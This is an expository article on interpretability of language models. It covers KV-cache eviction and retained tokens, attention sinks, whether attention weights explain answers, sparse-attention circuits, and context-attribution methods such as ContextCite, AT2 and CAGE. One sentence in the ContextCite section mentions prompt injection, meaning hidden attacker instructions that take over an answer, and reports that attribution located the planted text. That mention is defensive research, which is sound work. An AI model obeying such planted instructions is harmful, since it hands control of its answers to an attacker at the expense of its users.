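On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B kept 98% of its full-cache score with the cache cut by 75%, and 97% with a cut of 88%. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained all the model's parameters along with the scoring networks, and one of their comparisons suggests that this training matters. With the cache cut by 88%, StreamingLLM's fixed rule preserved 47% of the full-cache score, but 74% after the model was trained to work under that rule. The rule ignores the tokens' content, so the improvement must come from the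 model adapting to whatever stays in memory. Similarly, UNIREX's answering model learned to depend on the words that the extractor had highlighted.

Hauzenberger and colleagues examined the end of a randomly chosen piece of mathematical reasoning and counted how many heads in each layer had kept each token. The heads dropped plain numbers more often than other tokens. "Thus", "multiplies" and the equals sign survived in more heads and layers. In the first layer, nearly all heads kept nearly every token.

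The two pictures may be compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether numbers matter. The TRIM-KV picture shows a single head, which specialised in numbers, whereas a count over heads could hide one that keeps every number. The numbers may also have played different roles. The coffee shop problem states distances and times that the solution needs, while the numbers near the end of a long calculation are often intermediate results with no further use.

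The difference in training could matter too. TRIM-KV's gates learn to preserve the model's output, while KVpop's scoring networks learn to predict attention, which can be high even for a token that contributes little to the output. The two studies also used different texts, and only one retrained the model, so nobody can tell from these pictures which difference is responsible. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same texts and look at the same heads.

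How much each head keeps also depends on the method. KVpop gives every head the same number of entries. For comparison, Hauzenberger and colleagues trained an older method, Dynamic Memory Sparsification, which lets the number vary between heads, and measured what it deleted from 100 texts. A few heads kept almost everything, while many others, especially in the early and late layers, kept only the recent window. KVpop's design rules out this imbalance, so studying its caches would not reveal it.

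### What a viewer may conclude

Once an enforced eviction has deleted a token's entry from a particular head in a particular layer, no later step can read that entry there. This follows from how the software works, so it doesn't depend on a theory of the model or a choice of filler. However, other heads may still hold an entry for the token, earlier steps may have used the deleted entry, and the entries of later tokens may already contain information from it.

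The restriction to one head matters because different heads can keep different tokens. With 288 heads and 256 entries in each, the model has room for 73,728 entries. A text of 10,000 tokens could therefore lose 97% of its entries in every head and still have each token stored somewhere. A word is gone from the model's memory only if every head has deleted it, and a display that highlights every word kept by at least one head might highlight the whole text.

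We can conclude less from a kept entry than from a deleted one, because the model may not have used the entry it kept. A system like TRIM-KV deletes entries only when a list is full, and only enough to get back under the limit. If the limit is 256 and a head needs only 20 tokens, the other 236 places still fill up with the next-highest-scoring tokens.

The same colours can also show either which tokens TRIM-KV deleted or only how useful it predicted each token would be. If a film review has 200 tokens and each head has room for 256, TRIM-KV deletes nothing. The gates still score every token, and somebody could shade the review by those scores, with "superb" in dark blue and "cast" in pale grey. But every head can still attend to "cast", and because the scores play no part in attention, the model would give exactly the same answer with the gates switched off. A viewer therefore needs to know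 whether the system deleted the pale words, and whether it did so before or after the model wrote the answer.

With a full cache, researchers can check which entries later tokens attend to. In the follow-up study, Bui and colleagues did this for 98 long conversations that mixed text and images. They counted a token as still in use if it was among the 256 most attended entries for at least one token 4,096 or more positions later. In the attention head they show, 13.8% of tokens qualified. When they instead counted the tokens that together receive 99% of the attention, about 40% remained in use. Most entries in this head seem to lose importance over time, but the share depends heavily on the cutoff, and high attention doesn't prove that a token affected the answer.

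Apart from a few measurements of this kind, the evidence about which words are kept consists mainly of examples. All of TRIM-KV's pictures of retained tokens come from the first problem in AIME24, and Bui and colleagues chose which heads to show in detail. The finding about punctuation in GPT-2 comes from one text. KVpop's example was chosen at random, and its appendix adds a few more. Hauzenberger and colleagues also measured how well the scoring networks reproduced the ranking by future attention, and found that the networks kept 81% of the tokens they should have kept. That figure measures how closely the selection follows its training target, not whether it favors numbers or the word "thus". Even a pattern that held across thousands of texts would only show what a head stores. To show that the model needs the numbers stored by a head in layer 32, researchers would have to delete them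 from that head alone and see whether the arithmetic got worse.

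## Does a kept or attended token stand for its own word?

A display of retained tokens shows the word at each position the model kept. But from the second layer on, the key and value stored at that position also contain information from other tokens, so the word can be a poor guide to what is stored there.

For example, a two-layer model might read "The film was not good. Verdict:" and have to continue with "positive" or "negative". To keep the arithmetic simple, each token's vector has only two numbers, one for negation and one for praise. "Not" starts as (1, 0), "good" as (0, 1) and every other token as (0, 0). "Verdict:" counts as a single token.

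1. In the first layer, the full stop divides its attention equally between "not" and "good". Its vector becomes (0.5, 0.5).
2. The second layer computes the full stop's key and value from this new vector and stores them.
3. The system evicts the entries for all the words and keeps only those for the full stop.
4. The model reads "Verdict:". In the second layer, this token attends to the full stop and receives (0.5, 0.5), which means praise with a negation. The model writes "negative".

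The display now highlights only ".", although the answer depended on "not good". If the review had said "very good", the full stop's vector would have been (0, 0.5) and the answer would have been "positive", but the display would have looked the same.

The full stop also has an entry in the first layer. The model computed that entry from (0, 0) before any mixing, so it stands for the full stop alone. In a model with 36 layers, only the first layer's entries stand for their own tokens alone, because the other 35 layers compute theirs from mixed vectors.

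### What remains of a word after twelve layers

The example is an extreme case, since the full stop had no content of its own. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much mixing takes place in BERT, using 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens. They first checked whether a token's vector still identifies its word. They trained a linear map from the vectors of a given layer back to the original ones and looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text. Even at the twelfth and last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time.

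They also used gradients to estimate how strongly each input token affects the vector at a given position. The median share from the word at that position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the word itself at 30% of positions.

These results are compatible because a vector can retain enough of "good" to distinguish it from 57 other candidates even when most of what shaped the vector came from other tokens. The word's own share isn't negligible either, since an equal split among 58 tokens would give each only 1.7%. But the shares come from gradients, so they don't measure what removing a word would do. BERT also lets tokens attend to later ones, unlike models that write text.

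Tokens in BERT mixed mostly with nearby tokens, and the nearest neighbours contributed the most at every depth. A highlight on an ordinary word may therefore reasonably be read as pointing to the surrounding phrase. That reading is less safe for tokens that collect information from a whole sentence.

### Tokens that collect information from others

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a real case like the full stop in the example. They gave the smallest GPT-2 prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads copied the sentiment of "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the second "movie", where later heads read it to choose the next word. Other heads read the sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb. Evicting "incredible" after the model had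 read the prompt would have stopped heads from reading that word directly, but later heads could still have used the sentiment copied to the second "movie".

They also tested the model on real film reviews. They had identified a single direction in the model's vectors that separates positive from negative sentiment, so they could erase the component along it and leave the rest of each vector alone. Erasing it at every token removed 76% of the model's accuracy above chance. Erasing it only at commas removed 36%, even though a comma expresses no sentiment.

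In prompts that contain worked examples, some tokens also collect information from the text before them. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, on prompts in which each example ends with its label, as in "Review: … Sentiment: Positive". They prevented the label words from attending to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, while doing it in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen other words, made little difference. The label words had apparently collected the necessary information from the examples in the early layers.

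Not every model uses punctuation in this way. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer short logic questions with "true", "false" or "unknown". At each layer, they set the vectors of full stops and question marks to zero, or kept only those vectors and set all others to zero. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Part of the effect in GPT-2 may arise simply because the question mark comes last in their example prompt. Such models normally predict from the last position, so the question mark's vector would have to matter in the final layers.

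A second experiment avoids that problem. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop of one prompt, after a sentence like "Dave is nice", with the vector from a prompt that began "Ben is purple". They then asked whether Ben was purple. If the model's answer matches the other prompt, the full stop's vector must have held the sentence's information. In DeepSeek, this happened in about 60% of cases at layer 4 and about 20% at most other layers. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. The swap had almost no effect on Gemma. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the length of text each model can handle, or from Gemma having learned from a larger model, but they didn't test either explanation.

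*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023), which studies how models work out what a pronoun refers to, provides more evidence against a general rule. Earlier studies had found that late layers attend heavily to punctuation, but when the researchers intervened on the final full stops, they found no systematic effect on the answer.

Engineers can also train a model to store information about the surrounding text in punctuation tokens. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters paid more attention to separators (commas, full stops and line breaks) than to nouns and verbs. Their system keeps the first few tokens, the most recent ones and every separator in between, and hides everything else. Without further training, it cut Llama's KV cache by more than half on school mathematics problems,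 with comparable performance. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that separators already hold compressed versions of the text around them. But the recent tokens also stay visible, so the separators may not have had to hold much information.

They also trained smaller models with the same restriction in place. A word in a distant sentence can then affect the output only through the tokens that remain visible, so the models have to learn to store its information in those tokens. A display of the tokens in these models' memory would be mostly punctuation, whatever the text was about.

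Bui and colleagues hypothesize that the full stops some TRIM-KV heads keep may also store summaries, based on a picture of which tokens the heads kept. GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma differ so much that it would be risky to assume this holds for the Qwen model in that picture. Swapping the full stops' entries between two texts, in those heads only, would test the hypothesis directly.

### Attention sinks

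The first tokens of a text, which StreamingLLM always keeps, tend to draw a lot of attention without contributing any content. Researchers call them attention sinks. A model might need one because a head's attention weights always sum to one, so the head can't attend to nothing when no token is useful. It can instead put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which has nearly the same effect.

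In a model that writes text, the first token can't contain information from later tokens, because it can attend only to itself. If every prompt begins with the same marker, as in many chat systems, the marker's keys and values are the same for every prompt in every layer, so they can't contain information about a particular film review. TRIM-KV's gates nevertheless gave high scores to the marker that opens a turn in the conversation.

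Removing a sink can still make a model much worse. Chen and colleagues credit StreamingLLM's developers with the finding that perplexity rises noticeably when a model that keeps only recent tokens loses the cached entries for the first tokens. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink whose value is zero and spreads the other 10% over the rest of the text. Its output is one-tenth of the average value of those other tokens. Without the sink, their weights have to sum to one, so the output becomes ten times as large. A head that added very little now adds a strong signal that later layers weren't trained to handle.

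Chauhan and colleagues cite research suggesting that sinks are also useful because they stop the tokens' vectors from becoming too similar in long texts. On either account, the model needs a sink, but a reader learns nothing about the text from this. A display that ranks tokens by attention, or by the damage from evicting them, may therefore put an empty marker at the top.

### Do attention weights explain an answer?

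Attention sinks are one reason to distrust highlighted attention weights, but researchers were arguing about such weights before sinks became a topic. In the best-known dispute, summarised by Brunner and colleagues, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that one could replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones without changing its decision, and that the original weights agreed only weakly to moderately with gradients. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that alternative weights were indeed easy to construct, but that theirs did worse than the originals on a simple diagnostic task. This suggests that the weights a model learns aren't arbitrary, even if others would lead to the same decision.

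The experiments in this dispute used recurrent networks with a single layer of attention. Brunner and colleagues proved a related result for transformers. A head's output for a token is a weighted sum of vectors that can differ in at most $d_v$ independent directions, where $d_v$ is the length of the head's value vectors. If the text has $n$ tokens, there are at least

$$n - d_v - 1$$

independent ways to change the weights without affecting the output, as long as this number is positive. The 1 accounts for the requirement that the weights sum to one. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 100 tokens leaves at least 35 ways. The number grows with every additional token.

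Suppose the vectors are single numbers and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In the first case, the middle token gets by far the most attention. But if we remove it and divide its weight equally between the other two, the output is still 2, so the head didn't rely on the token it attended to most.

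Software can print the attention weights a model used, but the proof concerns what those weights mean. If much of a token's weight could move to other tokens without changing the output, the size of the weight doesn't measure the token's effect. Brunner and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the weights that has no influence on the output and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed a sharp peak of attention on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. So a picture of raw attention to full stops and commas, like the one that inspired SepLLM, is weak evidence that the model uses them.

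In transformers, a token's vector can also contain information from earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues found that in the later layers of their models, attention to the label words predicted the answer well, scoring nearly 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the vector at a label such as "Positive" had collected information from the review before it, so someone looking only at the attention weights would miss the review's contribution.

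Both sides of the dispute found that different weights can produce the same decision, so a high weight alone doesn't prove that the model relied on that token. But these alternatives don't show that the learned weights are useless. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) write that attention scores are intuitive and take little compute but don't directly measure causal influence. Attention can still help predict the effect of removing part of a text, provided that someone checks the predictions against real removals. Jain and Pinter, who had been on opposite sides, later worked together on FRESH, which uses attention weights only to pick a snippet.

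### Removing most of the connections

Attention might be easier to interpret if there were less of it. In an ordinary transformer, every token gives at least a tiny weight to every token it can attend to, so information can travel from a word to the answer by an enormous number of routes. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give trained models additional training that removes nearly all of these connections, which they call edges. For each pair of tokens in each head, a gate decides whether token $i$ can receive anything from token $j$:

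$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^{\top}k_j)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{output} = \left[A \odot \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]V$$

The gate is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i^{\top}k_j)$ and 0 otherwise, $d_k$ is the dimension of a key, and $\odot$ multiplies each attention weight by its gate. A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero, whereas a penalty on ordinary attention weights would only make them small. If all of a token's gates are closed, the head adds nothing to that token, which an ordinary head can't do, so the gates may also reduce the need for attention sinks.

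Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's error at or below a limit $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\big[|A_\ell|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \leq \tau$$

Here $|A_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The method adds $\lambda(\text{CE} - \tau)$ to the number of open gates and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. When the loss is below the limit $\tau$, $\lambda$ falls and training closes more gates, and when the loss is above it, $\lambda$ rises until the predictions recover. The researchers therefore don't have to guess how severe the penalty should be.

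| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, which correspond to perplexities about 2% and 4% worse than the original values. GPT-2 trained on 64-token texts, each containing 2,080 pairs, counting each token's connections to itself and to earlier tokens. An average head uses only 0.22% of these pairs, or about five, so most tokens receive nothing from most heads.

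The models also became easier to analyse. Draye and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. They ranked the attention heads by how much the model's preference for the right answer changed when they replaced a head's output with its output for an altered prompt. They then counted how many of the top heads they needed to account for 90% of the preference. For repeating a string of letters, they needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. Across the tasks they tested, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

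With so few edges, a researcher can start from the answer and trace the information back through the layers. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the measured influence of "large" on the answer "small", and all five carried it from the position of "large". In the original model, it took more than 40 heads to carry the same share.

Yet an open edge starts from a token's vector in a particular layer, and that vector can still contain information from other tokens. In this example, the keys that led those five heads to "large" depended on information about both "opposite" and "large". If we highlighted only the word where the final edges start, "large", we would miss the instruction that turned it into "small". Finding that instruction requires tracing an earlier step, which sparse attention makes practical.

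A closed gate does not quite prove that a word had no effect. The softmax runs before the gates, so a token behind a closed gate still takes up a share of the attention. If two tokens have weights of 0.5 each and the second token's gate is closed, the first contributes at half strength, whereas it would contribute at full strength if we deleted the second from the text. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. The original models may also reach the same answers in other ways.

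### Masking before reading and evicting afterwards

Masking a word before the model reads it tests whether the model relied on the word, while evicting the word's entry afterwards tests whether the model still needed that entry. With the review "The film was not good", the results might look like this:

| Change | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| Mask "not" before reading | 0.08 |
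| Evict "not" after reading | 0.91 |
| Mask "." before reading | 0.90 |
| Evict "." after reading | 0.45 |

These invented figures would mean that the answer depended on "not", but that its information had moved to other entries by the time of the eviction. The model also used the full stop's entry, but it didn't need the punctuation mark itself, presumably because another token would have collected the same information. If evicting a token has a large effect but masking it has none, this suggests that the entry holds something other than its own word, or that it serves as a sink.

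For a fair comparison, masking should use a placeholder so that the later words keep their positions, and the eviction has to cover every head and layer. A model computes the first word of its answer while it processes the last token of the prompt, so in this example the eviction must come after the full stop but before "Verdict:" to affect the verdict.

Wang and colleagues ran a test close to this one when they tried to shorten prompts that contain worked examples. They kept the label words and formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", and dropped the reviews. In one version, the model received only the kept words as text, as if the rest had been masked before reading. In the other, it received the vectors it had computed for those words while reading the full examples, as if the rest had been evicted afterwards. The table shows how often the model gave the same label as with the full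 prompt, averaged over four datasets.

| What the model received | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Label and formatting words as text | 51% | 53% |
| The same words' vectors after full reading | 79% | 89% |
| Vectors of formatting words and random other words | 49% | 49% |

In the last row, random words replaced the label words, and their poor result suggests that the labels had collected more information than most tokens. The best of 20 random sets reached 71% in GPT-J, so some other words had also collected a good deal. The experiment removed whole reviews instead of single words, and both models are old and small by current standards. Still, the first two rows would look identical in a display of kept tokens, even though their results in GPT-J differ by 36 points because of text that the display leaves out.

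## Which parts of a prompt led to a generated answer?

Masking parts of the input also works when the output is text instead of a label, but someone has to choose which words of the answer to explain. Suppose a prompt contains a company's leave rules ("New staff get 20 days"), Maria's staff record ("Maria is new and has used 8 days") and a question about how much leave she has left. The model answers, "Maria gets 20 days this year. She has 12 left."

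The rule about 20 days is essential to explaining the whole answer, because without it the model would have been very unlikely to write the first sentence. But the rule may look irrelevant if we only want to explain "She has 12 left". The model's earlier words become part of its input, so as long as "Maria gets 20 days this year" stays in place, the model can work out the 12 without the rule.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for scoring the parts of a prompt by their effect on a generated answer. It distinguishes the text that caused a statement from the text that supports it. If the rules give part-time staff 10 days and the model tells a part-timer that she gets 20, nothing in the prompt supports the answer. But removing the rule for full-time staff would probably change the answer, so context attribution can find the sentence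 that the model misapplied.

To explain a statement that runs from token $i$ to token $j$ of the answer, they measure

$$p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $C$ is the context, $Q$ is the question and $r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}$ is the answer up to that point. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it gets very small for long statements. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each come to about 0.00003, which is why researchers usually compare logarithms.

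### Why this word and not another

A single generated word can need several explanations. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods tend to highlight the last word of the prompt, "from", since it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That doesn't explain why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask why a model wrote one word (the target, $y_t$) instead of another (the foil, $y_f$). In one version, they set the vector of an input token $x_i$ to zero and compare what happens to both words:

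$$S^*(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the model's score for a word, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. The table uses invented numbers to show how the choice of foil changes the selection.

| Erased word | Fall in "barking" | Fall in "crying" | Fall in "walking" | Why not "crying"? | Why not "walking"? |
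|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| stop | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

"From" has the largest effect on "barking", but it promotes the other two verbs just as much. "Dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking", presumably because people are more likely to want a dog to stop barking than walking. Yin and Neubig found the same pattern for GPT-2.

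They also tested contrastive scores on sentences where grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 types of sentence, contrastive scores generally ranked such evidence higher than ordinary scores did, both in GPT-2 and in a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. Ordinary scores didn't always beat random ones. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. But the test assumes that a model uses the evidence a grammarian would point to, so it partly measures plausibility.

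Contrastive explanation works best when there is an obvious foil. A whole sentence usually has no obvious foil, and most methods for longer answers explain why the model wrote this statement rather than anything else.

### Removing random sets of sentences

ContextCite estimates the effect of each sentence in the context as follows:

1. Keep each sentence with a probability of one half and delete the others.
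2. Run the model on the remaining text, the question and the original answer, and record the probability $p$ of the statement to be explained.
3. Convert $p$ to $y = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to fit with a linear model.
4. Repeat this $n$ times with different random sets.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $y$ from which sentences were present, and show the sentences with the largest weights.

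The model doesn't have to write anything new in step 2, because it only scores an answer that already exists. The fit in step 5 uses a technique called LASSO, which minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - b - w^{\top} v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $v_i$ has a 1 for every sentence present in run $i$ and a 0 for every deleted one, $w$ contains the weights, and $b$ is a constant. The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, which is necessary because 32 runs couldn't otherwise determine the weights of 98 sentences. With this term, 32 runs can be enough if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether only a few do by counting the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The number was often small even when the context was long.

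One example is an answer about the weather in Antarctica, based on a context of 98 sentences. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the effect. Removing both changed the converted probability by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone, so a linear model is accurate in such a case.

In tests on question answering and news summaries, 32 runs were enough for ContextCite to match or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention averaged over all heads came close with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini, a smaller model. ContextCite also helped find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take control of the answer. It ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

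A typical run removes half of the context, so a weight describes a sentence's average effect in incomplete text, which can differ from its effect in the complete text. This helps with evidence like "superb" and "wonderful" in the film review, because some runs will remove both words. But it also makes the scores depend on how the model handles a document with half its sentences missing.

### Comparing scores with actual removals

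Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to evaluate attribution scores. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures what happens when the $k$ highest-scoring sentences are missing:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the top } k, Q)$$

where $R$ is the answer or the chosen statement. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.05, the drop is log 16, or about 2.8. A larger drop means that the method found more important sentences.

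The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether the scores also predict the effect of random removals. For each random set, researchers add up the scores of the sentences that remain and compare the totals with the answer's actual probabilities. The comparison uses a rank correlation, so only the order matters. Suppose three sentences have scores of 3, 1 and 0:

| Sentences that remain | Sum of their scores | Probability of the answer |
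|---|---|---|
| The first and second | 4 | 0.90 |
| The first | 3 | 0.70 |
| The second and third | 1 | 0.20 |
| The third | 0 | 0.30 |

The scores get the last two rows in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8 out of a possible 1.

Each measure favours methods that work the same way it does. ContextCite learns to predict the effects of random removals, and LDS tests exactly that. Removing one sentence at a time and picking the one with the largest effect gives the best possible top-1 drop by definition. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared ContextCite with AttriBoT, which approximates removing one part at a time but needs less compute. On the HotpotQA question set, using Qwen3-8B, their LDS was almost the same (0.87 for ContextCite and 0.85 for AttriBoT), but AttriBoT's top-1 drop was about twice as large (92.2 against 45.2).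 A claim that one method is more faithful than another should therefore specify the measure.

### Fewer runs and smaller units

ContextCite picks its random sets without using any information about the sentences. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAMAB, which uses the results so far to choose the next set. CAMAB estimates each sentence's weight and how uncertain that estimate is. Before each run, it draws a plausible value for every weight and keeps the sentences whose value is positive. Sentences that seem useful are therefore included often, and those with uncertain weights are still sometimes included.

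With 40 runs per question on HotpotQA, removing the sentence CAMAB ranked highest lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.521. The drop was 0.475 for SHAP (a general method based on Shapley values), 0.429 for ContextCite and 0.024 for a random sentence. Pan and colleagues report that CAMAB needs up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods for similar or better results. They concede that methods that explore more broadly may do better when the number of runs doesn't matter.

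Attention weights can reduce the cost much further, because the model computes them anyway. The difficulty is that heads do different things. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show this with a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head of Phi-3.5-mini attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

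$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

$\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to the source $s$ while the model writes the statement. To learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, the researchers remove random parts of many training examples and adjust the coefficients until the scores predict the effects of these removals. Scoring the sources for a new answer then requires no removals.

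"Learning to Attribute with Attention" reports that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that run many removals for every answer, but uses much less computation. AT2 partly addresses the objection that attention weights may not show what influenced an answer, because it learns a coefficient for each attention head from the effects of actual removals. But its scores for a new answer are predictions, and the coefficients apply only to the model that supplied the training examples.

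Many commercial models don't reveal probabilities, so the methods described so far can't be used on them. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, which can work with text alone. It removes part of the prompt, has the model write a new answer and scores how similar that answer is to the original. For instance, a model given a short biography of Beyoncé answers that she was born and raised in Houston. If the relevant passage is removed and the model replies that the answer isn't in the text, the similarity falls almost to zero.

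For a small summarisation model, rankings of prompt parts based on text similarity agreed only moderately with rankings based on probability (correlations of 0.43 to 0.58). The two approaches explain somewhat different things, because an answer can keep its meaning while its original wording becomes much less likely.

MExGen also avoids having to choose between scoring sentences and scoring words. It first scores whole sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again. For a document with 50 sentences of 20 words each, removing every word in turn takes 1,000 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 50 runs, and splitting the top three leaves 47 sentences and 60 words to score, which takes another 107 runs, for a total of 157.

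The scoring step can remove one unit at a time or use variants of LIME and SHAP that remove only a few units at once, which keeps the altered prompts close to the original. On questions about short passages, MExGen's variants scored 54.9 to 57.0 with Llama-3-8B, where a higher score means that removing the top-ranked text changes the answer more. A version of SHAP that splits the text without regard to grammar scored 38.5. Removing one unit at a time scored lowest of the MExGen variants, but only about two points below the best, so much of the advantage over SHAP seems to come from choosing sensible units.

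*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also splits the answer more finely. A sentence recommending a drug may mention both a benefit and a risk, each from a different part of the prompt, so the method attributes each key word separately. It uses a simple stand-in for the language model that stores each context token with a vector for the words before it. When the model writes a token, the stand-in finds the positions in the context where the preceding words were most similar, and takes a vote among them on whether that token should come next. Exact Shapley values are feasible to compute for this kind of vote, but would require far too much computation for the language model itself.

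Xiao and colleagues report 11% to 23% higher accuracy for TokenShapley on two sets of questions with known sources. But its formula gives a positive value only to context tokens identical to the generated token. It can find where the model copied "2019" from, but it can't give a positive value to a "not" that changed the answer. The vote is also not the language model's own computation. When Trinh and colleagues tested how well the values predict removal effects on HotpotQA, TokenShapley had an LDS of only 0.12 with Qwen3-8B. It did better on TyDi QA, where removing its top five parts had a larger effect than removing ContextCite's. TokenShapley therefore seems better suited to locating the source of a name or number than to measuring reliance in general.

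### Influence that passes through the answer

None of this solves the problem with Maria's leave, where the rule about 20 days affects the final sentence through words the model has already written. The problem gets worse with models that write pages of reasoning before a short answer. AT2 can score the sentences of this reasoning by their effect on the final answer, but these scores don't show which parts of the prompt led to the reasoning.

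*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) proposes a method called CAGE, which scores the influence of every earlier sentence on every generated sentence, including earlier parts of the answer. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the others so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to one. The result is a graph in which all arrows point forward in time. In Maria's case, the direct influences might look like this:

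| Influence on | The rule about 20 days | Maria's record | "Maria gets 20 days this year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria gets 20 days this year" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "She has 12 left" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Earlier methods would count only the prompt's direct influence on the last sentence, so Maria's record would get all the credit. CAGE also counts the prompt's influence through the intermediate sentence, so the rule gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the record gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

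For longer answers, the same calculation adds up every route through the graph. If $A$ is the table of direct influences, the total influences are

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers routes through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum is finite because no arrow points backwards.

The researchers tested CAGE on top of five ways of scoring direct influence, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that required multi-step reasoning. CAGE improved the attributions by up to 40% on average and 134% in the best case. In one example, the researchers explained the second and third sentences of an answer. Both CAGE and the earlier approach identified the two corresponding prompt sentences as influential, but only CAGE also identified another prompt sentence. The researchers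 interpret this as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has already written to avoid reusing it.

The graph simplifies how influence spreads by assuming that it multiplies along a route and adds up across routes. It cannot represent text that counted against the answer, because CAGE drops negative scores, which the paper says would make the totals unstable. The paper describes CAGE as a structured abstraction rather than an account of the model's internal computation. The graph's numbers can also differ from the effect of removing text and rerunning the model. Without the rule about 20 days, the model might write a different first sentence and never reach "She has 12 left", even if the rule's share in the graph is small.

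### Passages that repeat each other

Long prompts often repeat the same fact, especially if a search engine has supplied the documents. Suppose two passages both state the 20-day rule, and the probability of the model's answer is 0.90 with both passages, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. Removing one passage at a time gives each a score of only 0.02, even though the answer depends heavily on having at least one of them. A linear model fitted to all four combinations, as in ContextCite but without the LASSO penalty, splits the credit between them. Each passage gets a weight of 2.2, compared with 4.2 if it had been the only one stating the rule.

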